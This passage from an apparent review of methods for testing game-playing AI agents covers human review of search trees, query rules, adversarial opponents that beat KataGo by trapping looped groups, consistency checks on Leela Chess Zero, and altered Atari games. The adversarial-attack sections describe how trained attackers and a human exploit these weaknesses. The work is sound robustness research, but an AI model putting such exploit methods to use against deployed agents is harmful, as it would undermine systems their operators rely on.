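Khanna and colleagues chose the two decisions because they contained errors. A tester with a new agent doesn't know which decisions contain errors, and a single game of Tug of War can have 40 decisions. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues extended AAR/AI to deal with this problem. A reviewer using the extended method first looks at charts of the whole game, which show the health of the bases, the size of both armies and the agent's estimated chances of winning. The reviewer then picks a decision, watches the replay around it, and opens the search tree last.

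The paper demonstrates this with an invented user, Jane, who examines a game that the agent lost. She sees the health of the agent's bottom base start to fall at decision point 13 and works backwards. At decision point 11, the agent had expected its opponent to buy one building that produces Immortals, but the opponent bought nine that produce Marines. The agent then bought soldiers for the other lane. Jane also notices that the agent's estimated chances of winning start to swing wildly at decision point 13. In the tree, the agent estimates a 98.7 percent chance of winning for one purchase and a 0.5 percent chance for another that differs by one Marine building.

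Jane blames the transition model for being too sensitive to Marines. The value function could equally be at fault, and she would have to compare the two predicted states to find out. The example shows how a review could work, but Tabatabai and colleagues didn't test the new tool with real users. Their method also starts from visible trouble in one game, so it is better suited to explaining defeats than finding harmless errors. Covering many games would require an automated search, such as the query rules of C4RL.

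### Writing rules instead of reading trees

A person can write a query rule by thinking of something that should never happen, without having to find the error themselves. Lam and colleagues tested whether seven graduate students could do this. The students had all taken a course on reinforcement learning but had never seen the game or the agent. Each had a two-hour session, including a half-hour tutorial.

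The students wrote 126 rules. Lam and colleagues judged 98 to be sound, meaning that any violation proves an error. Another 12 described things that are usually true, so a violation is worth investigating. For example, one student expected the enemy's base to lose health whenever the agent had Banelings and the enemy had bought no Immortal buildings. This is likely, since Immortals are the counter to Banelings, but the game doesn't guarantee it. The remaining 16 rules were unsound because they rested on a false belief about the game.

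| Subject of the 110 usable rules | Number | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 61 | Soldiers exist without a building to produce them |
| Symmetry | 22 | Swapping the lanes does not swap the predictions |
| Possible range | 20 | A base has more than 2,000 points of health |
| Direction of change | 7 | A base gains health |

The largest group of causal rules, 26 in all, dealt with victories and defeats that the agent should not have predicted. Under one rule, the agent can't win in the top lane if its own base there has no health left. The agent broke this rule, which surprised Lam and colleagues.

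The paper also sorts the 110 usable rules by origin. Five were adapted from examples in a handout, 30 came from screenshots of flawed trees, and 76 were original. These numbers add up to 111, but either way about two-thirds were original. The 76 original rules probably represent fewer separate ideas, because one student wrote 41 of the usable rules, largely by checking the limits of a few quantities one after another. Another student wrote only 13, but they covered ten of the paper's 15 narrower categories.

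About one rule in eight was unsound, which compares well with the low precision in the AAR/AI experiment, although the two figures measure different things and these students knew much more about AI. An unsound rule could flag thousands of correct predictions, but a developer can discard all of those false alarms after examining the rule once, whereas each report from a reviewer has to be checked individually.

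### What people ask about a player

AAR/AI makes reviewers ask why an agent acted as it did. People who watch StarCraft II rarely ask that question unprompted. In *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues analyzed 1,024 explanations by professional commentators in ten tournament games between people. They sorted each explanation by the question or questions it answered.

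| Question answered | Explanations |
|---|---|
| What is happening? | 595 |
| What could happen? | 376 |
| How should someone play? | 233 |
| Was that a good move? | 112 |
| Why did the player do that? | 27 |
| Why didn't the player do something else? | 6 |

Commentators concentrate more on what is happening than on why, partly because they have little time to explain reasons during a live game. A reason has to connect an action to something earlier or later, and by then something new is happening. Penney and colleagues also gave 20 students who played StarCraft a recorded game that they could pause and rewind, and the students still concentrated more on what was happening than on why. According to Dodge and colleagues, the students also missed important events because there was so much to look through.

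The students' comments show how easily people find reasons that fit what they already believe. Both players in the recording were human professionals, but the researchers had told the students that one was an AI with flaws. One student decided that this player "must have been programmed to spam" and said it spread creep so thoroughly because it was an AI. When the player did something human, another student wondered whether the AI was trying to act like a person. A reviewer's account of why an agent made a move is therefore weak evidence unless something else, such as a search tree, supports it.

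### Reviewers who are weaker than the agent

The main objection to human review is that a reviewer's common sense may be wrong about a stronger player. For example, AlphaStar's decision to fight Zerglings with its workers looked like a mistake but worked. Penney and colleagues found that even very experienced people, including professional commentators and MaNa, had trouble judging some of AlphaStar's unconventional play. In an earlier study they describe, experienced players ranked StarCraft programs after playing against them, and their ranking differed from the one based on win rates in competitions.

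In chess, AlphaZero became known for giving up pieces for advantages that appeared many moves later. A weaker player could easily have marked these sacrifices as blunders. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that are uncommon in human games. They showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these ideas, together with AlphaZero's moves, and the grandmasters then did better on new positions of the same kind. This suggests that even a grandmaster's first impression of a strange AlphaZero move could be wrong. However, the test counted AlphaZero's own moves as correct, so it doesn't independently show that they were all the best moves.

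The objection is much weaker for errors that break the rules of the game. A beginner who can't judge whether an agent should attack the top lane can still see that a damaged base must not regain health, and a prediction that it will is wrong however skilled the agent is. Lam and colleagues rely on this distinction. They accept that a superhuman agent's reasoning may be too complex for people to follow as a whole, so they ask people to check only the separate predictions that go into it. Consistency checks work the same way. Someone who can't estimate the chance of winning can still see that it should not change when the two lanes swap places.

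Reviewers have to know the game's rules, and the 16 unsound query rules show that even careful people get some of them wrong. Reviewers also have to judge the agent by the rules it is playing under. The Go agent that rated a losing pass as a certain win was wrong under the computer rules, although most human players would have agreed that it had won.

People looking for faults can also easily mistake an opinion about strategy for a rule. One participant in the AAR/AI experiment reported that an extra Baneling had not raised the agent's estimated chance of winning above 98 percent. More soldiers usually help, but one more may make no measurable difference to an agent that far ahead.

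Reviewers can therefore settle only some disputes about an agent's reasoning by checking the game's rules. This works best for agents that learn their own transition model, such as the Tug of War agent. AlphaZero's errors are in its estimates of who is winning, which weaker players are least able to judge. Near the end of a game, a reviewer can check such an estimate by working out the result. Earlier, the most convincing way to show that the agent has misjudged a position is to beat it from there.

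## Adversarial tests: opponents trained to find weaknesses

An adversarial test freezes an agent and trains a new program purely to beat it, whereas an ordinary test uses opponents that are trying to play well. Timbers and colleagues ran an adversarial test on their version of AlphaZero. In the best-known case, a program that loses to amateurs won 97 percent of its games against KataGo, then the strongest public Go program, because KataGo misjudged positions that a beginner can usually handle.

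### Lee Sedol's move 78

People can find such weaknesses too. In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players. It lost the fourth game after leading until Lee's move 78, which he placed between AlphaGo's stones in the centre of the board. DeepMind said that AlphaGo's network had estimated the chance of a person playing there at about 1 in 10,000, so its search had probably barely examined the move.

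Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote during the game that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply at move 79. The value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70 percent chance of winning then, and the estimate did not fall sharply until around move 87.

AlphaGo's evaluation was wrong for about eight moves. Most professional commentators had not expected Lee Sedol's move either, so this was not a common-sense error. One win can't show whether Lee had found a lasting weakness or a single hard position, and he lost the next game. The team that beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row is better evidence of a lasting weakness, but it was one of thousands of teams that tried.

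### Searching for rare failures

A program that searches for failures can find them much faster than random testing. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tried such a search on two simulated tasks that have no opponent: driving around a track without hitting a wall, and keeping a humanoid body on its feet. After 300,000 training attempts, the humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 attempts. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 330,000 random attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more attempts than the agent's training took.

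The directed search used records of earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which had failed more often. A network trained on these records predicted the risk of failure from the starting conditions. The tester then generated many sets of starting conditions, ran the agent only on the set with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

Driving agents typically failed after about 1,000 random attempts or 5 directed ones, and the humanoid after 110,000 random attempts or 33 directed ones. Uesato and colleagues report that directed testing typically needed 198 times fewer attempts for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Most of the reduction for the humanoid came from the learned predictor, since repeating the starts that had caused falls in training still took about 10,000 attempts.

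A search like this finds failures without showing how common they are, since it deliberately picks bad cases. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by weighting each result:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,c_t$$

Here *c*ₜ is 1 if the agent fails in attempt *t* and 0 otherwise, *p*(*x*) is the probability of starting from *x* in normal use, and *q*(*x*) is the probability of starting from *x* in the search. If a start is 1,000 times as likely in the search as in normal use, a failure from it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The correction requires *p*, which is available for a simulator but not for a game against the public, because nobody knows how often future opponents will steer towards a given position.

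The method also assumes that the finished agent fails in similar ways to its earlier versions. The assumption held for these two tasks but only partly holds for KataGo.

### Training an opponent against KataGo

KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does, and chooses its moves with a tree search. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move, and each visit adds roughly one position to the tree. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo plays better than any person with more than about 128 visits per move.

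The attacking program had to follow the rules of Go. It could run KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to the network's weights. In self-play, a program uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves. The attacker's search instead used KataGo's network whenever it was KataGo's turn, so it planned against the moves KataGo was likely to make, even bad ones. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because copying KataGo's would have taught it to play like KataGo.

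An untrained attacker would lose almost every game to a strong version of KataGo and learn very little. Wang and colleagues therefore started it against early versions of KataGo without search. They moved it to a harder opponent each time it won more than half of its games, or three-quarters in the later stages, and finally raised KataGo's search to 131,072 visits. An attack that worked on an early version often failed against later ones, which suggests that the weaknesses changed during KataGo's training.

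The first attacker beat KataGo only when KataGo did little or no searching. Much like the opponent that Timbers and colleagues trained, it left dead stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed and lost under the computer rules. This happened in 247 of 250 test games. After KataGo's last move, its network estimated a chance of winning above 99.5 percent and an average lead of 135 points, but KataGo lost by an average of 86 points.

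KataGo had trained under these computer rules, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its optional features for human play. Both facts are evidence against some people's suspicion that it was only following human custom.

Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The first attacker lost every game against this protected version. However, in some positions where a player should pass, the protected KataGo instead made moves that lost stones. They trained a second attacker against the protected version, and it found a much more serious weakness.

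### Loops of stones

In Go, neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The second attacker begins by placing a small group that appears to be lost. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a loop. The attacker gradually surrounds the loop from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. KataGo could normally save the loop by capturing the small group inside.

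The attacker used 600 visits per move in these tests.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search clearly helped KataGo, but it still lost most games at 10 million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary's win rate at that setting is less certain than the others near the top of the table, because 36 wins in 50 games are compatible with a true rate of about 58 to 84 percent.

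Training the attacker took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on one V100, a graphics processor for data centres. Wang and colleagues estimate that this is 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 7.6 percent as much computation as KataGo, won 94 percent of its games against the protected KataGo at 4,096 visits.

### KataGo's estimate before and after the capture

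KataGo's value estimates show that these losses involved errors of evaluation as well as bad moves. A typical game goes through four stages.

| Stage of the game | Winner if both sides now play perfectly | KataGo's estimate of its own chance |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker is surrounding the loop | KataGo | Usually above 99% |
| KataGo has missed its last chance to save the loop | The attacker | Often still above 99% |
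| The attacker is one move from the capture | The attacker | Often drops sharply only now |
| The attacker has captured the loop | The attacker | Close to zero |

The estimate in the first row is not clearly wrong, because KataGo can still win and its value function learned to predict the results of games against itself, in which neither side sets this trap. The second row is evidence of an error, because no sequence of moves can then save the game. In 25 sampled games that KataGo lost with less search, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after its last chance to save the game. In 25 games at 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves, so the attacker apparently learned to set traps that take more moves to play out and are harder for the search to find in time.

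The trap can take many moves, as in one game that Wang and colleagues analyse. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 percent before move 10. The attacker placed its small group at move 20 and began surrounding the loop around move 74. KataGo could have saved the loop with a simple move until the attacker's move 189. After that, KataGo's position was lost, but the game continued for another 109 moves.

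David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggests that the network passes information from stone to stone around the loop without detecting when it has returned to its starting point. The network may then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues supported this explanation by finding positions in which changing the colour of one stone broke the loop and dramatically changed the estimates of many KataGo versions, even though it did not affect who was winning.

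Search can correct a wrong estimate by looking ahead to the capture. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight. They then took five positions from games it had lost with 1 million visits. With 1 billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

### An attacker that loses to beginners

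One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the attacker in both games the paper shows. Wang and colleagues also let the public play the attacker online for a month. It earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, over more than 2,300 games.

Amateurs beat the attacker, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats everyone else. The attacker must therefore be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo. Wins by a stronger Go player would not have shown this, because any agent loses to a sufficiently better one. When the attacker played people, its search modeled them as KataGo, so a better model of human play might have helped it, though Wang and colleagues doubt that it would have helped much.

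Elo ratings can't describe this cycle. A score of 97.3 percent would put the attacker about 620 points above KataGo, but its games against people would put it thousands of points below. Wang and colleagues see the result as evidence against Czarnecki and colleagues' view that cycles shrink as players get stronger. That view may still hold, because the attacker isn't a strong player in general. But a tester who chose only strong opponents would have left this attacker out.

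### Other programs and a human attacker

Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs that Wang and colleagues consider superhuman at the settings they used. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs, and the attacker was still planning its moves as if it were playing KataGo's network.

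After studying the attacker's games, Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help against the strongest KataGo bot then available on KGS, an online Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other people have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

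Pelrine, a human player, needed only a general plan to carry out the attack: build the inner group, let the program surround it, surround the program's stones, and secure the capture before the program defends. The attack therefore does not depend on an exact sequence of moves that only a computer could find.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's training games from positions with loops that he had selected by hand. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games when KataGo searched. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired versions, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits. It still captured loops, but it built them at the side of the board instead of in a corner.

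In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair and two other repairs on later versions of KataGo. The table shows the best results they list for attacks on loops. The last column gives the computation used to train the attacker, including the earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the computation used to train its target. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training took more computation than Wang and colleagues estimated, so the original attack's share is lower here, at 10 percent.

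| Target | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Attacker's share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, before any repair | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| A program with a vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

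The attackers' win rates from 2023 to 2024 show that the repair had not removed the problem. The rise in those rates doesn't show that KataGo became weaker, because each version faced a different attacker. Training the May 2024 attacker took only about 290 V100-days beyond the 3,378 already spent on the attacker it was based on.

Another attacker found a weakness unrelated to loops. It beat the December 2023 version in 91 percent of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo apparently relied on recapturing a stone, which the rules forbade because it would have repeated an earlier position. KataGo's network receives a map of the moves this rule forbids, and giving away the stones would have gained nothing even if the recapture had been legal. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

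For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. After nine rounds, KataGo beat nearly all the earlier attackers, but at 4,096 visits it lost most of its games against the last one. The loops differed only in details a person would hardly notice, such as the size of the group inside. The defence also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go, and the unrepaired 2022 version beat it in 66 percent of games.

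The third repair replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The resulting program beat professionals in two of three games. Even the original attacker, which had never trained against it, won 2.5 percent of games, and a retrained one won 78 percent. The retrained attacker used more than four times as much computation as its target. Still, the result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks alone cause the problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only opponents with the same weaknesses.

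A program fails the proposed standard of *human robustness* if a person of ordinary skill could take over at certain moments and consistently get a much better result on purpose. None of the repaired programs met this standard, because an amateur can defend against all of these attacks almost every time.

No program in these tests withstood every newly trained attacker. The newest version of KataGo tested dates from May 2024. The repairs made attacks harder, and learning to resist any single known attack took little computation. Over nine rounds of attack and defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend faster ways of finding varied attacks, and training against a whole population of strategies. AlphaStar's league was an early example of such a population, but AlphaStar's losses to cannon rushes suggest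 that this training can still leave weaknesses.

Later work also looks for weaknesses without training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for a varied set of situations in which an agent plays badly. This takes less computation than training an attacker and doesn't depend on how the agent works internally. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) gives the attacker a different goal. It tests a model that predicts sequences of moves in a board game, and the attacker chooses the legal move most likely to make the model continue with an illegal one. This tests reasoning more directly, because an illegal move is an error regardless of who would have won.

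### What success and failure prove

Go has no luck or hidden information, so if an agent loses to an adversary from a winning position, it must have made a bad move. The agent's own estimates are needed to show that a false evaluation contributed, and KataGo's estimates showed that one did. In poker or a real-time strategy game, a loss is weaker evidence of a bad move, because an agent can also lose through predictability or bad luck.

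The attack must also leave the agent a fair chance to respond. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removed some of the actions of self-play agents, mostly in small poker games. In one family of these games, removing carefully chosen actions did 2.2 to 4.8 times as much damage as removing random ones. This shows how much the agents depended on a few important actions, but it is weak evidence of reasoning errors, because a perfect player would also do worse without its best actions.

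KataGo's search often found the right move when it looked far enough ahead, so its losses came largely from errors in the estimates that the search relied on. The losses also don't show that its usual win rate was misleading about ordinary opponents. Loops are very rare in normal games, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited them between KataGo's release in 2019 and their own attack.

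A failed attack is much harder to interpret than a successful one. One attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained against the ninth-round KataGo stopped improving with a win rate of 4 percent at 4,096 visits. Another attacker won 59 percent of its games against the same program at the same setting, so the first result alone would have made the defence look nearly complete when it wasn't. Similarly, three of the attackers in the earlier rounds did poorly against the versions they had trained to beat. The final attacker beat those versions too, so the earlier attackers had probably got stuck during training.

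## Controlled changes: positions and games altered on purpose

An adversarial test needs an opponent that can beat the agent, but a tester can also show that an agent contradicts itself without playing a full game. The tester changes something that should not affect the agent's answer, or should affect it in a known direction, and compares the answers before and after. In chess, such tests have shown that a superhuman program gave equivalent positions very different chances of winning. In Atari games, agents with high scores often did far worse when researchers made the game easier.

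### Tests that need no right answer

Nobody can look up the true chance of winning from a complicated chess position, so a tester can't simply mark a program's estimate right or wrong. Software engineers call this the *oracle problem*. *Metamorphic testing* avoids it by checking how a program's answers to related inputs fit together, as *A Geometric Stability Analysis of Large Language Models in Chess Evaluation* (2025) explains. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, write the general rule like this:

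$$P(x_1,x_2,\ldots)\;\Rightarrow\;Q(f(x_1),f(x_2),\ldots)$$

Some tests compare a program's answers to related inputs, where the correct answers must also be related in a known way. If the program's answers aren't related that way, at least one of them is wrong. C4RL's symmetry rules, which swapped the lanes in Tug of War, were tests of this kind. The required relation can also be an inequality. For example, extra money should never lower a Tug of War player's chance of winning under best play, because the player can leave it unspent.

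For a chess example, take a position with White to move and a White knight on f3. The tester exchanges the colours and flips the board from top to bottom, so the knight becomes a Black knight on f6 and it is Black's turn. Black now has exactly the chances that White had before. Leela Chess Zero, the program that Fluri and colleagues studied most closely, gives an expected result *q* for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and a probability *d* of a draw. The chance of winning follows from these two numbers:

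$$p_{\text{win}}=\frac{q+1-d}{2}$$

Suppose that *q* is 0.60 for the original position and 0.30 for the mirrored one, and that *d* is 0.20 for both. The program gives the same player a 70 percent chance of winning in the original position and 55 percent in the mirrored one. If the true chance is 70 percent, the second estimate is wrong by 15 points. If it is 62.5 percent, both are wrong by 7.5 points. Whatever the true chance is, at least one estimate is wrong by at least 7.5 points, half the gap between them.

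As with query rules, passing the test proves much less. A program that gave every position a 50 percent chance would never contradict itself.

### Contradictions in Leela Chess Zero

Leela is an open-source program that searches much like AlphaZero. Fluri and colleagues had it search 400 nodes per position, enough for superhuman play. They ran four checks and measured how much the values of *q* differed, after adjusting for whose turn it was.

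| Check | What the tester does | Differ by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | Rotates or reflects the board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | Plays the move Leela rates best | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | Plays the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirrored position | Exchanges the two sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

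Rotating the board doesn't change a player's chances if there are no pawns, which move in only one direction, and neither player can castle. Such positions are rare in real games, so Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 of them, with the same four pieces on each side. The other checks used 400,000 positions from the middle of master-level games. A forced move can't change a player's chances because the player had no choice. Leela's recommended move shouldn't change them much either, because Leela's estimate is meant to assume best play already. Small differences after a recommended move are legitimate, since the result becomes a little more certain with every move.

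Large contradictions were rare. A difference of 0.5, which is 25 percentage points of winning chance if the chance of a draw stays the same, occurred in about 180 of the rotated positions and about 120 of the positions with a recommended move. Those 120 came from real games, so unusual positions can't explain all the large contradictions.

Leela did best on mirrored positions, probably because of how its input is encoded. Programs modelled on AlphaZero usually encode the board from the perspective of the player to move, so a mirrored position gives the network almost the same input as the original. A good result on this check may therefore be weak evidence of good judgement.

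In the worst examples that Fluri and colleagues show, rotating or reflecting the board changed Leela's estimate of a player's chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance at 68 percent and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to zero because the move allowed White to checkmate, so the error would have affected the game.

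More search made Leela more consistent. These are the results for recommended moves:

| Nodes searched | Differ by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

The network alone was very inconsistent, and even a short search corrected most of its large errors. After that, progress was slower. Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, reduced the failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the difference. At that rate, halving the number of differences above 0.05 takes nearly four times as much search.

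Sampling positions at random is a slow way to find large contradictions, so Fluri and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm. It started with 1,000 random positions, favoured those where Leela's evaluation changed most when the board was rotated by 180 degrees, swapped pieces between them, made small random changes and repeated the process. With Leela searching 1,600 nodes, the two evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in 0.2 to 0.5 percent of the positions from this search, compared with 0.05 percent of random ones. Like a trained opponent's wins, the higher rate doesn't measure how often Leela fails in normal play.

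### Equal strength, unequal consistency

Two programs can be equally strong and still differ in how often they contradict themselves. Fluri and colleagues tested two versions of Stockfish, one with a neural network and one with an older evaluation formula handwritten by chess experts. They adjusted how much each version searched until it scored about half the points against Leela. This took about 81,000 nodes for the network version and about 4.1 million for the older one.

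Although the two versions of Stockfish had similar results against Leela, the network version had more differences above 0.25 in all four checks. On mirrored positions, for example, its rate was 4.7 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for the older version. The older version's advantage seems to have come from its longer search. When Fluri and colleagues limited it to 81,000 nodes, it was no more consistent overall than the network version and did much worse on rotated boards. These rates aren't comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish reports a win as certain when it rates one as only very likely, which exaggerates the differences.

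The choice of positions and settings also affects how inconsistent a program looks. *A Geometric Stability Analysis* describes a study in which Méndez and colleagues tested Stockfish on more than 40,000 positions and found noticeable deviations for every relation they checked. Stockfish was much more consistent in a further test that used deeper searches, positions from real games and different versions of the program.

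The same paper uses rotations, reflections and exchanges of colour to test language models that judge chess positions. It adds a test particularly suited to language models, in which a position is described once in standard chess notation and once in ordinary language. Both descriptions should receive the same evaluation.

### The Pong agent and its opponent's paddle

Checks on Leela compare numbers that the program reports. If a reactive agent reports only its actions, a tester can change the game and see whether the agent still plays well. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues did this with Atari video games, a long-standing test for reinforcement learning, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). They used HackAtari, a collection of altered games that was introduced in *HackAtari* (2024) and has grown to more than 224 variations. HackAtari changes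 numbers in a game's memory while the game runs, because the original source code isn't public.

In Pong, two players each move a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the first to score 21 points wins. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle is usually at about the same height as the ball. An agent can learn to infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle without learning to follow the ball itself.

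Blüml and colleagues tested for this shortcut with a "lazy" opponent, which stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. The ball moves as before, so a player who watches it is at no disadvantage. Most agents went from winning easily to losing badly. The scores below are the player's points minus the opponent's, and the agents are named after their training methods.

| Player | Original opponent | Lazy opponent |
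|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| People with a few minutes' practice | −15 | −12 |
| Random moves | −21 | −21 |

This is strong evidence that five of the six agents depended on how the opponent moved. IMPALA lost little, so training on Pong doesn't always produce this shortcut. IMPALA also played the original game worse than most of the others, so choosing an agent by its original score would have ruled out the one that coped best with the change.

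The test is less conclusive about what the agents used the opponent's paddle for. They had never seen a ball approach while the opponent stood still, so the unfamiliar picture might have disrupted their play in some other way. Blüml and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which hiding the opponent also hurt agents' play, which fits their explanation but has the same problem. A more precise test would move the opponent's paddle up or down by a set distance. If the agent infers the ball's height from that paddle, its own paddle should be off target by a predictable amount.

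To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues calculate the relative change in performance:

$$\text{PC}=\frac{(M_{\text{alt}}-R_{\text{alt}})-(M_{\text{orig}}-R_{\text{orig}})}{|M_{\text{orig}}-R_{\text{orig}}|}$$

Here *M* is the player's score and *R* is the score from random moves, in the altered and the original game. By this measure, PPO's performance in Pong fell by 85 percent and people's rose by 55 percent. The human gain is less impressive than it sounds, because people improved by three points from a very low score and the uncertainty ranges for their two scores overlap heavily.

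The agents also did badly in many other games. Even IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that Blüml and colleagues also tested on people. Agents that received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture handled colour changes well but still had trouble with most changes to how a game worked.

### Testing what saliency maps seem to show

Someone trying to explain an agent's actions might look at a *saliency map*, a picture of the screen that highlights the parts that most affect the network's output. These maps are often made by blurring small areas of the screen and measuring how much the output changes. According to Blüml and colleagues, maps for a PPO agent playing Pong highlight the ball and both paddles. A viewer would reasonably conclude that the agent was following the ball, and would miss how much it depended on the opponent.

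Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps and found 46 claims in 11 papers. Of these claims, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three had any further experimental support. Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations on agents they had trained, using versions of two Atari games in which they could rearrange objects and change the displayed score.

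The first explanation concerned Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Skilled agents often open a tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball destroy bricks from behind, and observers have claimed that agents aim for the tunnel. The saliency map supported this claim because it highlighted the area around a tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways to move the tunnel. The highlight became weaker when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right. It also changed when they reflected the whole scene, including the ball and the paddle. The highlight evidently depended on the tunnel's location, so it was not evidence that the agent had a general idea of a tunnel. However, the experiment measured the highlight and not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still have aimed at some tunnels.

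The other two explanations concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The maps often highlighted the score on the screen as strongly as the player's character, though the displayed number has no effect on what happens in the game. Atrey and colleagues ran separate tests in which they changed only this number, keeping it fixed, making it fall steadily, resetting it to zero every few steps, or replacing it with random values. The agent's reward changed by different amounts, often because the agent died early, while the highlight on the score stayed much the same. This suggests that the maps correctly marked the score as important, but a viewer could not have told from them how much a given change would hurt the agent.

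Atrey and colleagues suggest that the agent may have used the score to track its progress along a memorised route, which is possible because Amidar plays out the same way each time. If so, the agent won points by a method that human players would not recognise as understanding the game.

The last explanation was that the agent watched for nearby enemies. Enemies close to the player looked brighter to people viewing the maps, but when Atrey and colleagues measured 1,000 frames, they found no consistent relationship between brightness and distance. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on brightness, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04. The agent may still have avoided nearby enemies, since the experiment tested only whether the map showed it doing so.

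### Irrelevant changes and new tasks

One objection to altered games is that they are unfair. An agent trained on only one version of Pong was never rewarded for coping with another. Its network may choose almost any action when the screen looks unfamiliar, so a bad result might show only that the agent can't adapt, not that it makes errors in ordinary play.

Blüml and colleagues accept this objection to earlier tests that made games harder, so they use changes that make games easier, or at least no harder, for people. If an agent then fails, the difficulty of the game can't explain the failure. This answers part of the objection well, but an easier game can be just as unfamiliar as a harder one.

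The comparison with people is also uneven. The analysis included 128 people, about eight or nine per game. Each practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played the altered version for 15. Some of their improvement may therefore have come from practice. They could also learn during the final 15 minutes, while the agents could not. People also begin with years of experience in which an object's colour rarely affects how it moves.

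Interpreting these tests more fairly requires knowing what each change does to the game. Atrey and colleagues distinguish changes that preserve the relevant facts of a scene, such as reflecting it, from "fat-hand" changes, which are meant to alter one thing but also alter others. The altered Atari games include both kinds. The table gives average scores for PPO and for people.

| Change | PPO, original | PPO, altered | People, original | People, altered |
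|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: the player's boxer becomes red | 99 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still while a chicken crosses the road | 31 | 8 | 18 | 36 |
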